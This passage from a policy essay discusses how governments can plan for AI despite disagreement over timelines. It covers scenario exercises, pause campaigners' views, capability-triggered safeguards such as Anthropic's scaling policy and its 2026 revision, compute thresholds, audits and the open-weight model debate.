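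Because forecasts differ by decades, officials need several scenarios, preferably from people who disagree. *AI Scenarios 2030*, from Britain's Government Office for Science, presents five. It combines six major uncertainties in different ways and leaves out any action by the British government, so that departments can add a policy and see what changes. The five scenarios in the Centre for Future Generations' *The future of AI* range from a new "AI winter", in which progress stalls, to an intelligence explosion. A retraining scheme might fail in the intelligence explosion but be useful in the other four, and officials would learn more from both results than from either alone.

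### Can a government ignore the date?

Some campaigners for an AI pause think timelines no longer affect what anyone should do. In their view, the risk has been too high for years, so a pause is right however quickly AI advances. They distrust any plan that has to change with each new forecast, and complain that people abandon good projects that would produce results in 2029 for worse ones that finish sooner.

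Campaigners for a pause in AI development have a point about small revisions to forecasts. A government that wants a pause this year should not change its mind because the median forecast moves from 2030 to 2028. But its case for a pause still depends on a rough forecast. If dangerous AI were forty years away, a pause now would delay new medicines for little benefit, and the government could pause later. The campaigners can ignore the exact date because they already believe the danger is near.

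*Radical Optionality* assumes only that there is a real possibility of transformative AI within ten years. Governments will take years to build the capacity to deal with it, so they should begin before it exists. Even the slower forecasts are compatible with this argument, since forecasts from the Forecasting Research Institute's panel imply roughly a one-in-five chance of AGI by 2039. The argument justifies hiring inspectors and writing emergency laws more easily than it justifies stopping development.

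### Who can change the trigger?

Strict rules that apply only once a model can do something dangerous could let people who disagree about when that will happen agree on a plan. A legislator who thinks dangerous AI is decades away loses little by accepting such rules, because she doesn't expect them to apply soon.

AI companies have tried linking stricter safeguards to what their models can do. In 2023 Anthropic published a policy that did this and promised to pause if its safeguards fell behind. In May 2025 it applied stricter safeguards to a new model, Claude Opus 4, because it could no longer rule out that the model would help people make biological weapons. The company could still sell the model with those safeguards in place.

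In February 2026, however, Anthropic weakened its promise to pause, which no longer applied if the company lacked a significant lead over its competitors. Its reason was that pausing alone could leave the most advanced AI to less careful rivals. But companies are under the most pressure to take risks when the race is close, which is when the promise no longer applies. Anthropic did pause some of its riskier training later in the year, so it may still act with caution, but outsiders can't plan on it.

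The Environment Agency faces no such competitive pressure, because no rival gains if it raises a flood wall. The flood payments in Bangladesh were dependable because donors had committed the money before the river rose. An AI trigger would probably be more reliable if a law applied it to every competing company and independent testers decided when a model had met it. A law can change too, but it is usually harder to change than a company policy or an executive order such as Biden's.

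The choice of measurement also matters. Biden's reporting rule measured the computing power used to train a model. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that better methods keep making it cheaper to train a capable model, so a dangerous one could eventually fall below a fixed threshold. Testing what a model can do avoids this problem but can miss abilities the testers didn't think to look for.

### Common ground and real conflict

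People in all three camps could support independent audits, incident reports, protection for whistleblowers and DNA screening. Narayanan and Kapoor want these measures because they would help against ordinary misuse. Someone who expects superintelligence soon could support them because audits and whistleblowers might reveal that a company was losing control of its models. Campaigners for a pause would consider these measures far too little, but would have no reason to oppose them.

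Technology for verifying an agreement between countries might also attract wide support, as long as building it does not commit anyone to a pause. The AI Futures Project needs it for its plan. Narayanan and Kapoor favour more international cooperation on AI, though they might worry that a government able to monitor every data centre would use that ability for other purposes.

The positions conflict over open-weight models. Narayanan and Kapoor cautiously favour them because they spread power and let defenders use the same tools as attackers. But if superintelligence is possible, releasing a model that could help build it might be a disaster. Narayanan and Kapoor say compromise is unlikely to work on such questions, because a measure that reduces one danger can increase the other.

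Collingridge's advice to prefer decisions that are easy to correct helps a little here. A government can lift a restriction, but nobody can recall a model after thousands of people have downloaded it. Narayanan and Kapoor fear that restrictions would grow with each new technology. Their account of encryption policy is mixed evidence for this. The US government limited exports of encryption software and investigated a programmer who released some, but court rulings and executive action eventually rolled back the restrictions. A temporary restriction on the most capable open models, which would expire unless legislators renewed it, would therefore be easier to correct than a release, though it would still burden researchers and small companies while it lasted.

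Disagreement about dates does not explain why governments have done so little about measures that nearly everyone accepts. In May 2026, Narayanan and Kapoor found no concrete federal action on transparency, audits or legal protection for safety researchers, all of which both sides support. Some states had passed transparency laws by then. In September, six technology companies accepted outside auditors, but only in a voluntary accord.
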